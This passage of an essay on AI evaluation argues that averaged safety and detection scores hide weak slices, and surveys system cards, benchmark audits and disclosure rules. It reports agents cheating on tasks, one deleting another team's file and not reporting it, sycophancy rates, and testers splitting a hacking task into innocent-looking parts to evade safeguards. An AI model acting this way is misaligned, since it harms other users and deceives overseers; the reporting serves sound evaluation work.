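| Illegal activities | 18.3% | 13.3% |

Illegal activities had the fewest unsafe answers of any category, but those answers were the most likely to be actionable. Nearly three-quarters were, compared with a little over a third for violence and terrorism. A developer who prioritized categories by unsafe rate would therefore address illegal activities last.

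The differences are only a few points, and AI judges supplied most of the labels, with human experts checking samples. Actionability is also only one kind of severity. It suits crimes, which have steps a chatbot can explain, but a message that encourages someone to harm themselves can do serious harm without any instructions. Still, a rate that counts every unsafe answer equally gives a vulgar joke the same weight as usable criminal advice.

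The worst model also differed by category. Kimi-K2.5 had the highest unsafe rate overall, 28.4% compared with 23.6% for DeepSeek-V3.2, and the highest in six of the seven categories. In the seventh, sexual content, DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest rate of the four models, at 32.1%. A company that chose between these two by the overall rate would pick DeepSeek-V3.2, which is weaker on sexual content.

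### Who acts on the headline

News coverage of Gray Swan's cheating test led with the averages. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reported that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models were far less likely to cheat, followed by a summary line on whether this was the end of reward hacking (the technical name for such cheating). Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the system in 0.8% of scenarios. The 0.8% is actually a share of runs, since 0.8% of the test's 25 scenarios would be a fifth of one scenario. The difference matters because a model that cheats in a small share of scenarios is predictable, while one that cheats in a small share of runs may not be.

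The same average also gives all cheating equal weight. In an example from Faisal, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. That run counts as much toward the cheating rate as one in which an agent merely tampered with its own score.

Articles like these are direct evidence of what readers see, but only indirect evidence of what they do. A company that buys access to a model may well read the system card or run its own tests. Developers certainly look beyond their own headline scores. Before releasing Fable 5.1, Anthropic changed the app's system prompt to address self-harm weaknesses that its experts had found. So the people best able to fix a weak slice are also the most likely to know about it. Journalists, the public and small businesses that build on the API have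 less time and expertise to read a report of more than 200 pages.

Even the summary of a system card can omit a weak result without saying anything false. According to the executive summary for Fable 5.1, the model did about as well in long conversations as the earlier Mythos 5. This is true for suicide and self-harm, where the two scored 60% and 54%, but comparing the model with a weak predecessor doesn't show how well it did. The summary doesn't mention self-harm in this context. Anthropic did mention self-harm in the summary of its card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because results there had got worse. In its card for Opus 5, Anthropic similarly described the model's behaviour in long conversations as in line with its predecessor's. If summaries mainly report changes, they can omit a weakness that persists from one model to the next.

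### Where the comparison with object detection breaks down

Many safety scores are pooled across categories, so they can hide failures in a small category more thoroughly than mAP hides failures in a rare class. In other respects, the comparison with mAP makes safety scores look worse than they are.

Evaluators have to define categories of harm themselves, and they do so differently. Anthropic uses 16, AILuminate 12, Contreras ten and Yang and colleagues seven, one of which is "other". The categories also overlap. Contreras acknowledges that bad medical advice can count as misinformation or as unqualified professional advice. Redrawing the boundaries can raise or lower the worst score, as it can with object classes, although people evaluating driving systems could at least agree on which objects were strollers and which pedestrians were children.

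In Anthropic's long-conversation tests, the standard for a pass also varies by area, whereas nuScenes applies the same distance limits to a car and a bicycle. Anthropic warns readers not to compare scores between areas, so the 60% for self-harm and 84% for child safety don't prove that the model is worse at one than the other. It is safer to compare different models, or the API and the app, within the same area, because the grading rules stay the same.

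Anthropic ran its harmful-request tests without the additional safeguards it uses in its products, such as software that scans conversations as they happen. These safeguards can stop some of a model's answers from reaching users, which can also change which slice is weakest. Suppose a model fails in 40% of conversations on one subject and 2% on another, and a filter catches 99% of the failures on the first but none on the second. The product then fails in 0.4% of conversations on the first subject and 2% on the second.

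Filters don't always work, however. The testers who split a hacking task into innocent-looking parts got past Fable 5.1's safeguards because no single part broke the rules. When a filter blocks a request in some of Anthropic's products, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, so the newer model's scores don't cover that answer. Anthropic does include this fallback in its tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions for the model in a web page or file.

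The biggest difference is that system cards often publish the breakdown. Every weak result for Fable 5.1 described here comes from Anthropic's own card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections for difficult prompts, users under 18, multi-message jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules), and simulated mental-health conversations. It also reports how well people can monitor the model's reasoning, both in each test environment and in aggregate. OpenAI's October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), divides the safety tests in much the same way, and its November *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections for biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities. Gray Swan also reports its 17 benchmarks separately. Its report on Gemini 4 Hydrogen lists rates of 18.6% for cheating, 17.0% for sycophancy (telling users what they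 want to hear) and 30.7% for dark patterns (ways of manipulating users).

So the criticism that safety scores hide failures applies less to a system card than to a leaderboard or a news story that repeats one number. But a breakdown covers only the divisions its publisher chose. A harmless rate for each of 16 policy areas could still combine results from seven languages, and a rate for each language could still combine single requests of very different kinds. Anthropic's test of influence operations, for example, contains 160 conversations, ten from each of 16 scenarios. If the model fails every conversation in one scenario, the score falls by only about six points.

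### When an average is representative

An average is a fair summary of its parts when they are all close to it. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose a way to measure this, which they call HARMONY. They applied it to 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 language models. The tests cover knowledge and reasoning, not safety, but the method would work for any score that divides into parts. It has three steps:

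1. Software sorts the questions into groups, or subdomains, on which the model's predictions are similar.
2. It calculates the model's accuracy in each subdomain.
3. It gives each subdomain a weight, p, that is large if the subdomain has many questions and an accuracy near the overall average, and then measures how evenly the weights are spread.

In symbols, for k subdomains,

p ∝ share of questions × exp(−((subdomain accuracy − overall accuracy) ÷ b)²)

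HARMONY = −(sum of p × ln p) ÷ ln k

The weights add up to 1, and b is a scale that depends on how much the accuracies typically vary, with a minimum of two percentage points. HARMONY runs from 0 to 1. If ten subdomains are equally large and the model scores 80% on each, HARMONY is 1.

To test whether low HARMONY matters, Uzunoğlu and colleagues removed questions that closely resembled others, removing more from benchmarks with low HARMONY. Accuracy hardly changed on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but it often shifted by a statistically significant amount on PubMedQA, which covers medical research. The published PubMedQA scores had therefore depended on how many near-duplicates of each kind of question the test contained. They recommend reporting each benchmark's HARMONY next to accuracy.

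HARMONY has serious gaps as a safety check. If the model scores 80% on nine of the ten subdomains and 0% on the tenth, HARMONY falls only to 0.95, because nine of the ten weights are still equal. It is also 0.95 if the model scores 100% on the tenth, so it doesn't distinguish a complete failure from a perfect result. HARMONY can also be low when the average describes every subdomain exactly. With two subdomains, equal accuracy on both, and 90% of the questions in one of them, it is 0.47. HARMONY is better suited to flagging benchmarks whose scores should be broken down by subdomain than to showing that a model has no hidden failures. Uzunoğlu and colleagues present it only as a diagnostic of representativeness, not of a benchmark's overall quality.

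Whether an average is good enough also depends on the claim that somebody wants to make with it. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, points out that a benchmark result usually reaches a practical conclusion through several steps, often with evidence from separate studies. A model does well on a test, so it has some ability, so a product built on it will do a job well, so the product is safe to use under human review. Each step may have good evidence and the conclusion may still not follow:

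support for step 1 and support for step 2 ⇏ support for step 1 followed by step 2

The steps connect only if each study starts from what the previous one measured. For each pair of consecutive studies, Reynolds compares the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. Reynolds cites a real case in which companies advertised legal-research tools as free of invented answers, basing the claim on how they had built the tools. Independent testers later found invented answers in more than 17% of queries.

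An average can discard detail that a later step needs. Suppose two chatbots are each harmless in 90% of cases, but one fails equally often on all ten subjects tested, while the other fails every time on one subject and never on the other nine. The average is enough to support the claim that about 10% of further prompts drawn in the same way would fail, but it is useless for a claim about that one subject. Reynolds concludes that anyone who reports a result must keep as much detail as its declared use requires. Reynolds also opposes replacing the five comparisons with an overall rating, which would bring back the original problem.

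Applying the comparison to Anthropic's figures shows that a good score can fall far short of what someone needs to make a decision. Suppose a charity wants to build a support service for people in distress on Fable 5.1 and relies on the model's 99.3% score for single requests about suicide and self-harm.

| | Anthropic's test of single requests | The charity's service |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Model without a system prompt | Model with the charity's instructions and any filters |
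| Population | Test prompts in seven languages | People who contact the charity |
| Conditions | One message | Long and repeated conversations |
| Outcome | The answer did not assist harm | The person was safer afterwards |
| Period | The version released in September 2026 | As long as the service runs, through later updates |

None of the five rows matches the charity's conditions. The 60% for long conversations on the API is closer and is a much better warning, but the users in that test were simulated. The 94% in claude.ai shows that good instructions can help a lot. That result came with Anthropic's system prompt, so the charity would have to test its own.

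## What laws, standards and published reports disclose now

AI companies that publish safety results by subject, language or conversation length mostly do so by choice. Where a law or regulator calls for separate results, they are usually for different groups of people. The main examples are medical devices in the United States and AI uses that the European Union classes as high-risk. For pedestrian braking in cars, the US regulator instead wrote separate tests, all of which a car must pass.

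### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies many of its strictest duties only to high-risk systems. These include AI used for hiring, education, biometrics and access to essential services, and AI built into certain regulated products. The company that puts such a system on the market, called the provider, must supply instructions to the organisations that use it.

The European Commission's *Article 13*, an online copy of the law as it stood in July 2026, lists what the instructions must contain. The provider must state the system's accuracy, the metrics used to measure it, and the known or foreseeable circumstances that could change it. The provider must also describe performance on the specific groups of people the system is meant for, but only "when appropriate". The European Commission's *Article 15* repeats the duty to declare accuracy and its metrics. It requires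 only an "appropriate" level of accuracy, so the Act sets no numerical minimum for any group or for the average.

Providers must also keep technical documentation for the authorities. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires this to include accuracy for specific groups as well as overall accuracy, along with test logs and signed test reports. If the logs record enough about each case, an inspector could calculate results for subsets of cases that the provider never reported. The provider must also explain why its performance metrics suit the system, so a company that relied on a pooled average would have to defend that choice, though only to the authorities.

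These articles don't specify which groups a provider should report on or whether it should also report on combinations of groups. A provider could publish separate figures for women and for darker-skinned people but none for darker-skinned women, whose error rate may be much higher than either group's.

The Act also requires less disclosure about slices that aren't groups of people, such as night-time images or a rare type of object. The closest requirement is to disclose circumstances that affect accuracy. A warning that accuracy falls in the dark might satisfy it, even without a figure for the drop.

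Ordinary cars are largely outside these rules. The Act lists vehicle-approval law in section B of its Annex I and leaves the detailed requirements for vehicles to that law. Article 13 therefore doesn't require a car company to publish a detector's accuracy on children.

The public should eventually be able to read the instructions for many stand-alone systems. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* requires providers to file them in an EU database, which its *Frequently Asked Questions* describes as public. But providers do not file instructions for systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum or border control, and only national authorities can see the entries for some security-related systems. These exceptions include police face recognition, where poor accuracy on one subset of cases can lead to a wrongful arrest.

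None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, adds that the later date covers products in section A of Annex I.

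### Medical devices in the United States

In 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft guide for companies seeking permission to sell AI-enabled devices. It warns that when a company tests a device only on the whole population, acceptable results in some subgroups may mask worse results in others, and that poor performance in a subgroup could make the device unsafe for those patients.

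FDA recommends that a company plan its subgroup analysis before the study. The subgroups should generally cover:

- sex, age, race and ethnicity
- disease variables, such as severity
- the hospital or clinic and the equipment that produced the data
- where relevant, the user's skill and the settings of the device

This list goes well beyond demographics, and comparing sites or scanners could expose failures that no patient characteristic explains. Following the list might not have exposed the chest-drain problem, though, because the drain would be covered by the last item, other relevant confounding factors, only if someone had thought of it as one.

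The sample size that FDA expects for a subgroup depends on what the company wants to claim. To advertise good performance in that subgroup, the company needs a statistically significant result from an adequately large sample. Without such a claim, it should include a "reasonable" number of patients, so that the result has some meaning. This is a practical compromise, because requiring large samples in every subgroup could make a study impossibly expensive, but many subgroup results will be imprecise. For example, if a device detects 27 of 30 cases in a subgroup, its sensitivity (the medical name for recall) is 90%, with a Wilson interval from 74% to 97%.

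The FDA wants companies to explain on a device's label how the device performs across important subgroups, and to give a confidence interval with every estimate. If users can choose between operating thresholds, the label should describe performance at each one, with subgroup results where applicable.

The label should also list known limitations. FDA's example is a device whose training data included only a few patients with a rare form of a disease. A doctor would benefit from knowing about this limitation when the device suggests that diagnosis. But FDA cautions that telling users about a device's serious weakness for some group may not be enough to control the risk. The company might have to fix the device or narrow its intended use.

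The public may see less than the doctor. FDA publishes a summary of most decisions to allow a device on the market, and the draft lists what companies should put in it:

- how the device uses AI and what class of model it contains
- the size, source and demographic make-up of the training and test data
- the statistical confidence of its predictions
- plans for updates

Subgroup performance is not on that list. A company could include it in a model card, a short standard description of the device that FDA encourages but does not require. Readers might therefore learn that 8% of the test patients were over 80, but not how well the device worked on them.

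FDA's draft guidance, issued in January 2025, is not binding, and even a final version would generally contain only recommendations. The agency had not finalised it by October 2026. FDA's plan for fiscal 2026 put it on the B-list, for guidance that the agency completes if resources permit. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalising it is now among the top priorities for fiscal 2027, which runs to the end of September 2027. FDA also plans to draft separate advice on generative AI.

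### Automatic emergency braking

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127) is the closest US car regulation comes to a rule about detecting pedestrians. NHTSA adopted it in 2024 to require automatic emergency braking, including braking for pedestrians, on new light vehicles. The standard specifies test situations in which a car must avoid hitting a dummy, but it does not score the detector.

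In the pedestrian tests, an adult dummy crosses from the right or the left, stands in the road, or walks ahead of the car in the same direction. A child dummy runs out from behind parked cars. Some tests take place in the dark, with the headlights on low or high beam. Two more tests check for false alarms. The car must not brake hard when it drives over a steel plate or between two parked vehicles. A car that stops for the adults but hits the child fails, as it would under a scoring rule that set a minimum for every class.

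Because the tests measure whether the whole car stops, a wrong label doesn't count against a car that brakes in time.

Each test still covers a narrow range of conditions. The child test takes place only in daylight, although Li and colleagues found that detectors missed children more often at night. The standard has no test with a cyclist, a wheelchair user or a stroller, so a car could pass every test and still fail to brake for any of them.

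A single pass is also weak statistical evidence, since a car that hits the dummy in 10% of runs would still pass a single run 90% of the time. Car makers have to certify that their vehicles comply, and NHTSA can check them at any speed within a test's range. This gives makers a reason to build in a margin of safety, but buyers can't learn the failure rate from a certificate or a pass.

The deadline for car makers to meet the standard was September 1, 2029. An amendment from November 2024, the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), corrected an error in the hidden-pedestrian test and denied several other requests to change the rule. But Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, wrote in April that later regulatory action, a lawsuit and a freeze by the Trump administration had left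 companies unsure when the rule would apply and in what form.

### Frontier models

The laws on the most capable general-purpose models focus on catastrophes. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It does not require results broken down by language, type of user or length of conversation.

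A chatbot's answers to people who are thinking about suicide fall outside that definition, because the harm occurs in many separate conversations. A developer could leave out its results on self-harm and still comply with this part of the law.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 starts at the same time and adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor might find a weak category that the developer missed. But a duty to be audited or to report incidents is not a duty to publish results for each category, and incident reports cover a failure only after it has happened.

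The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asks for more detail about test results. It is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories assess at least four risks separately: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They send the results to the EU's AI Office, so a good result on one risk can't hide a bad result on another from the regulator. The public gets a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

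The code also asks for at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. These help an official judge whether the test measures what its name suggests. They are less useful for finding rare failures. If a model fails on 5% of a test's cases, the chance that five random examples include a failure is

1 − 0.95^5 = 23%

### Voluntary standards and a comparison

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance for companies. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) notes that accuracy measurements "may include disaggregation of results for different data segments", meaning per-slice results. In 2026 NIST released a draft of further voluntary guidance, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*.

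For road vehicles, the international standard ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers the safety of AI components, including harm caused by inadequate output. ISO sells the full text. The free summary describes the scope but gives no minimum score for any class of object, so the public can't use it to find out how well a compliant car must detect children.

| Regime | Who must report | Which slices | Floor | What the public sees |
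|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Groups of people, "when appropriate" in the instructions | "Appropriate" accuracy, with no number | Instructions for many stand-alone systems |
| FDA draft guidance | Nobody yet; FDA recommends it to device makers | Patient groups, disease, site, equipment | No general minimum | A summary that need not include subgroup results |
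| FMVSS 127 | Car makers certify compliance; start date uncertain | Adult or child, movement, lighting | Avoid contact in every pedestrian test | No failure rates |
| State laws on frontier models | Large developers | Mainly catastrophic risks | No required score | Safety frameworks and, in California, summaries of risk assessments |
| EU code of practice | Companies that sign it | Each major risk | Each company sets its own limits | A summary, if needed |
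| NIST and ISO documents | Nobody, unless a contract or another rule requires it | NIST suggests data segments | No general minimum score | Whatever the company publishes |

FMVSS 127 sets the clearest minimum requirements but provides the least detailed results. The FDA draft has the most useful list of slices but recommends most of the reporting rather than requiring it. For ordinary use of a general-purpose chatbot, none of these regimes clearly gives the public a right to see results by subject.

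### How much companies and researchers report

Public summaries of medical devices have often lacked subgroup results. *How Medical AI Devices Are Evaluated* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) examined 130 AI devices that FDA had approved between 2015 and 2020. The public documents mentioned performance by demographic subgroup for only 17 of them. *A Scoping Review of Reporting Gaps in FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024) covered 692 devices and found that 3.6% of the summaries reported patients' race or ethnicity. Both reviews predate FDA's draft, so they don't show whether it has changed anything. They also measured only what companies published, and FDA's reviewers may have seen more.

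Researchers who create tests for language models differ in which details they leave out. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) begins with two reports that gave the same model scores about ten points apart on the same software-engineering test. The reports had used different scaffolds, the software that lets a model take actions and use tools. After an afternoon of reading, Moghadasi and Ghaderi still couldn't tell which score to cite.

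They then audited the papers that introduced twelve well-known benchmarks. Eight of the benchmarks test agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, and the other four are older tests of coding, mathematics or general knowledge. They scored each paper in five fields, giving 0 for absent information, 0.5 for partial information and 1 for complete information.

| Field | What a complete entry contains | Agent benchmarks | Older benchmarks |
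|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Exact version, subset and grading software | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | Scaffold, tools, stopping rule and exact test environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Inference settings | How the model produced its answers, and how many attempts it had | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens, money or time | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failure breakdown | Kinds of failure, with counts, linked to tasks | 0.31 | 0.62 |
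| **Mean** | | **0.38** | **0.66** |

The failure breakdown is the field closest to per-slice reporting. Among the agent papers, only AgentBench got full marks for it. AgentBench counts outcomes such as invalid actions and running out of steps separately for each of its eight environments. Three papers got half marks and four got none. The SWE-bench paper, which presents a test of fixing real software faults, got none because it describes typical mistakes without counting them.

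Such a breakdown may show why an agent failed but not on which tasks. If a fifth of failures were time-outs, a reader would still need to know whether they were spread evenly across tasks or came from one kind. Moghadasi and Ghaderi partly address this by requiring authors to link the counts to tasks or classes of tasks.

A breakdown can still mislead if details are missing from the other fields. Running a full agent benchmark can cost thousands of dollars per model, so researchers sometimes test on part of it without saying so. If that part contains few tasks of some kind, failures on those tasks almost disappear, much as rare classes drop out of the smaller LVIS test set. The test date also matters, because a company can start running a different model under the same name.

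The audit's averages need careful reading. MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, both have a mean of 0.50, but GSM8K got zero for its failure breakdown, while MMLU got half marks for that and zero for cost. Readers can see this difference because Moghadasi and Ghaderi publish all five scores. Removing the harness field, which applies only to agents, would slightly lower the agent papers' mean, from 0.38 to 0.36, although Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the field pulls that mean down. Much of the gap comes from the identity and cost fields.

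Twelve papers are too few to describe the whole field. A single auditor scored them in one pass, and several scores were close calls. The audit covers the papers that introduced each benchmark, some of them several years old, so it doesn't measure how much AI companies now disclose when they report scores on those benchmarks.

Every zero in the audit was for missing information, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi found no false statements. They conclude that test software that records the details automatically during each run would help more than stricter peer review. Such software would work well for versions, costs and dates, but for a breakdown by slice, someone would also have to decide in advance which slices to record.

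## What a requirement for per-slice results should contain

Since 2018, researchers have published several proposals for reporting AI test results in more detail. Each adds something the earlier ones lack, and a regulator could build most of a disclosure rule from them.

### Five proposals, from model cards to Evaluation Cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposes that developers publish a one- or two-page record with every trained model. The main part of the record is results broken down by recording equipment, surroundings and groups of people, and by combinations of these.

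A model card also lists separately the factors that could affect performance and the factors that the developer tested, and the developer has to explain any difference between the two lists. In the sample card for a network that recognises smiles, skin type is only on the first list, because the test photographs had no labels for it. Readers can therefore see that the developer did not test whether skin type affects performance. But Mitchell and colleagues concede that a card is only as reliable as the people who write it, and that no standard is likely to prevent misleading cards soon.

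Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, showed that honest evaluators can miss a failure because of how they design the test. Suppose they compare a face recognition system's accuracy on men and women, but leave out everyone with glasses so that glasses don't affect the comparison. If the system fails mainly on women with glasses, the test will show no gap. A test that uses only photographs in which software has already detected a face also leaves out the people whose faces the software missed. Barocas and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to publish their design choices along with the results.

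Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023), in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, asked for the result on every test case, together with that case's labels, which would let readers calculate slices that the developer never reported. This was rare at the time. They cite an analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* makes the same argument and presents OpenEval, an archive of 10 million model responses to 155,000 test items, which shows that such releases are feasible on a large scale.

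*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The criteria cover the number of test items, how any subset was chosen, the statistical uncertainty, the model version and which safeguards were switched on. The checklist also recommends reporting the maximum score as well as the mean, because a single dangerous answer can matter more than typical behaviour. But it does not include results by category, so a developer could satisfy all 28 criteria and still publish one average that hides high scores on the most dangerous topics.

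*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a public database of about 102,000 published results for language models. The database files every score under a path with up to five levels: a family of benchmarks, a composite of several benchmarks, a single benchmark, a split (a slice) and a metric. A separate field records whether the result is a summary score, because publishers often mix summary scores with individual ones. For example, one source file for GPT-4o lists a mean of 0.634 alongside the scores that went into it.

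The database can only organise published information, and most of it is incomplete. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test is missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric.

### Seven items that a developer should have to disclose

Taken together, these proposals and the failures in earlier sections suggest a minimum of seven items.

1. *The averaging rule and its weights.* In the earlier example with cars and wheelchair users, the choice of rule alone halved the detector's recall. Readers who know the weights can also replace them. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, found that about 30% of the prompts in data from LMArena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers, concerned software development and AI. A novelist choosing a chatbot might want to give those prompts no weight at all, and the researchers built a tool that allows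 this.
2. *Every slice's score, with the number of independent cases and a confidence interval.* Otherwise readers can't tell a reliable 100% from a perfect result on five cases. Failure rates are better than success rates here. Barocas and colleagues quote a warning from NIST that readers barely notice differences between numbers near 100%. A fall from 99.5% to 99.0% sounds trivial, but it doubles the failures.
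3. *Every slice that the developer left out or merged, with the reason.* This would have revealed why the detector CMT scores 70.3 on ten nuScenes classes and 44.4 on 18.
4. *The worst slice, next to the headline score wherever the developer publishes it.* A full table on page 150 of a system card is little help to someone who reads only the announcement. The developer should also say how many slices it compared, so that readers can allow for bad luck in the lowest score.
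5. *Misses and false alarms in each slice at the operating threshold.* A detector can have a perfect AP on wheelchair users and still ignore all of them at the threshold that the car uses.
6. *The severity of the failures in each slice.* When Claude Fable 5.1 passed 60% of long conversations about self-harm, the figure did not distinguish a misguided remark about coping from dangerous advice.
7. *The configuration tested, including the version, instructions, safeguards and test conditions.* In the Evaluation Cards database, two organisations report 20.9% and 61.8% for Llama 3.2 on the same knowledge test, MMLU-Pro. Without the settings, a reader can't tell which figure applies to a product.

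### The disclosure for one nuScenes detector

The table applies the seven items to the late-fusion system of Ma and colleagues.

| Item | Late fusion on nuScenes | Public? |
|---|---|---|
| Headline and averaging rule | 57.0, the plain mean of AP over 18 classes | Yes |
| Slice scores | AP for every class, from 11.4 to 89.2, and for objects within and beyond 30 metres | Yes |
| Number of cases | 1,820 adults, 19 children and 3 police officers; anyone can count the rest in the public annotations | Yes |
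| Confidence intervals | **Missing** | No |
| Slices left out | Wheelchairs, animals and bicycle racks | Yes |
| Slices merged | Bendy and rigid buses; ambulances and police cars | Yes |
| Worst slice | Debris (11.4) among the classes; children beyond 30 metres score 1.5 | Yes |
| Misses and false alarms at the operating threshold | **Missing**, along with the threshold itself | No |
| Severity of failures | **Missing**, for instance how many of the missed children were in the car's path | No |
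| Configuration | CenterPoint for lidar and Co-DINO for the camera; 360 milliseconds per frame | Partly |

The configuration row is incomplete because it is unclear whether the scenes used to tune the system's confidences were also the test scenes.

Readers can check the headline score against the slice scores. The 18 class scores add up to 1,026.7, and dividing by 18 gives 57.0. A developer required to publish both would find it hard to misstate only one of them.

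No car uses this research system, so it has no real operating threshold, and Ma and colleagues had no duty to choose one. A company selling a similar detector would have an operating threshold, and the three missing rows would then matter most for safety because they would show how often the car fails to react to a child, how certain that figure is, and how many of those failures could have led to a collision.

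The interval would be wide. If the detector found 15 of the 19 children at its operating threshold, its recall would be 79%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 57% to 91%.

Filling the gaps would not require more driving. Anyone with the detector's saved predictions could choose a threshold, count the misses in each class and calculate intervals. With a measure of danger such as Ceccarelli and Montecchi's, they could also estimate how many misses were critical. Publishing results for every test case, as Burnell and colleagues recommend, would let outsiders fill all three rows.

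### Who chooses the slices, and when

Most of these proposals are voluntary. Melanie Mitchell, a co-author of the 2023 article on instance-level results, says in the Santa Fe Institute's *Study rethinking how we report AI research* that new publishing habits can't be enough, because so much AI development happens in companies. She suggests required tests, like those for medical products, might be the next step.

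A requirement has to specify who picks the slices. If developers can pick them after seeing the results, they can divide the data in whichever way makes the results look best. Developers should therefore have to file their list of slices with a regulator or auditor before testing starts. Barocas and colleagues similarly distinguish confirmatory evaluations, which test a hypothesis stated in advance, from exploratory ones, which look for patterns. They consider most well-known studies of performance gaps exploratory.

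There are three possible sources for the list, and each has a different weakness:

- A regulator can set the same slices for every company, which makes products comparable. But official lists change slowly, and few people would have thought to include stopped school buses before Waymo's cars began passing them.
- A developer can derive slices from a hazard analysis, by working through the ways in which its product could hurt someone. Each hazard becomes a slice, such as children stepping out from behind parked cars, or people in distress who write to a chatbot for an hour. The developer knows the product best, but also has a reason to overlook hazards that would embarrass it.
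- Outsiders can propose slices that the developer missed. They are more independent, but they often lack access to the system's parts and the money for a large test.

Under a sensible rule, the regulator would set a short common list of slices, the developer would add slices from its hazard analysis, and an auditor could add a few more before the test. The developer would also have to list any hazard it couldn't test and explain why, as in the two lists on a model card.

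Developers should still publish failures they discover later. They would mark the affected slices as exploratory and retest them on new cases. They would also permanently add to the list any situation that caused a serious incident.

### Where to set a floor

Disclosure works when the people at risk, or someone acting for them, can use the information. A hospital that learns a scanner performs poorly on one group of patients can send those patients for another test. A company can avoid a chatbot that is weak in its customers' language. But a pedestrian cannot choose which detector an approaching car uses, so publishing the detector's miss rate does little to protect them.

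Floors are therefore most justified when three conditions hold: the failure could cause serious and irreversible harm, the people affected can't avoid the system, and there is an agreed way to measure the failure. Detecting children near a car meets all three. The floor should apply to misses at the operating threshold within a stated distance. Showing with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1% would require testing at least 299 children with no misses, so the 19 children in the nuScenes validation scenes are too few.

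Chatbot conversations about suicide meet the first condition. They arguably also meet the second, because someone in crisis is unlikely to compare system cards. They do not yet meet the third, because companies write their own tests and grading rules, and a company could pass a 95% floor by grading more leniently. Until regulators have a common test, it would be better to require companies to publish the result with the grading rules and a count of failures by severity.

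For most other slices, disclosure is enough. The Evaluation Cards database sets no pass marks because Reuel and colleagues think whether a score is adequate depends on the use and the jurisdiction. That is reasonable for a mathematics test that serves many purposes, but it would be too permissive for emergency braking, where the purpose is clear.

### What auditors should see and the public should not

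The AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from an international network of public AI evaluation bodies, distinguishes three audiences. The public gets enough information to understand a result, but not enough to help anyone misuse the model. Trusted bodies, such as governments and independent overseers, get more sensitive details under controls. Developers get whatever they need to fix the problem, including the exact weaknesses.

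The public should see the seven items, except any that would make misuse easier. An auditor should also see the test cases, the result on each one, the group labels and the successful attacks. The auditor can then recalculate the headline score, check that no slice is missing and divide the results in ways the developer did not report.

If a developer withholds the result for a slice, the public table should still include a row for it, because readers might not notice or ask about a missing row. The row should give the reason and include a signed statement from the auditor. If the slice has a floor, the auditor should at least state whether the system met it. Under STREAM, a developer can similarly leave sensitive details out of its report if an independent body has received them and vouches for them in the report.

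### Cost

Testing many slices properly can be expensive. Kawano and colleagues cite a figure of $9,337 for running one language model through HELM, a large collection of tests. Sorting existing results into slices costs little if the cases are labeled, but collecting enough cases for each slice can cost a lot.

Anthropic's test of harmful requests covers 16 policy areas and seven languages, which makes 112 combinations. To put the failure rate below 1% in each one would take at least

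112 × 299 = 33,488 flawless answers

If a person needed ten minutes to grade each answer, the grading would take almost 5,600 hours.

A rule need not demand this precision everywhere. Large samples are necessary where it sets a minimum score, but elsewhere a wide interval is acceptable as long as the developer publishes it. Random samples and smoothing can reduce the cost further. The AAIMES guide also says disclosure should be proportionate to a system's risk and potential impact.

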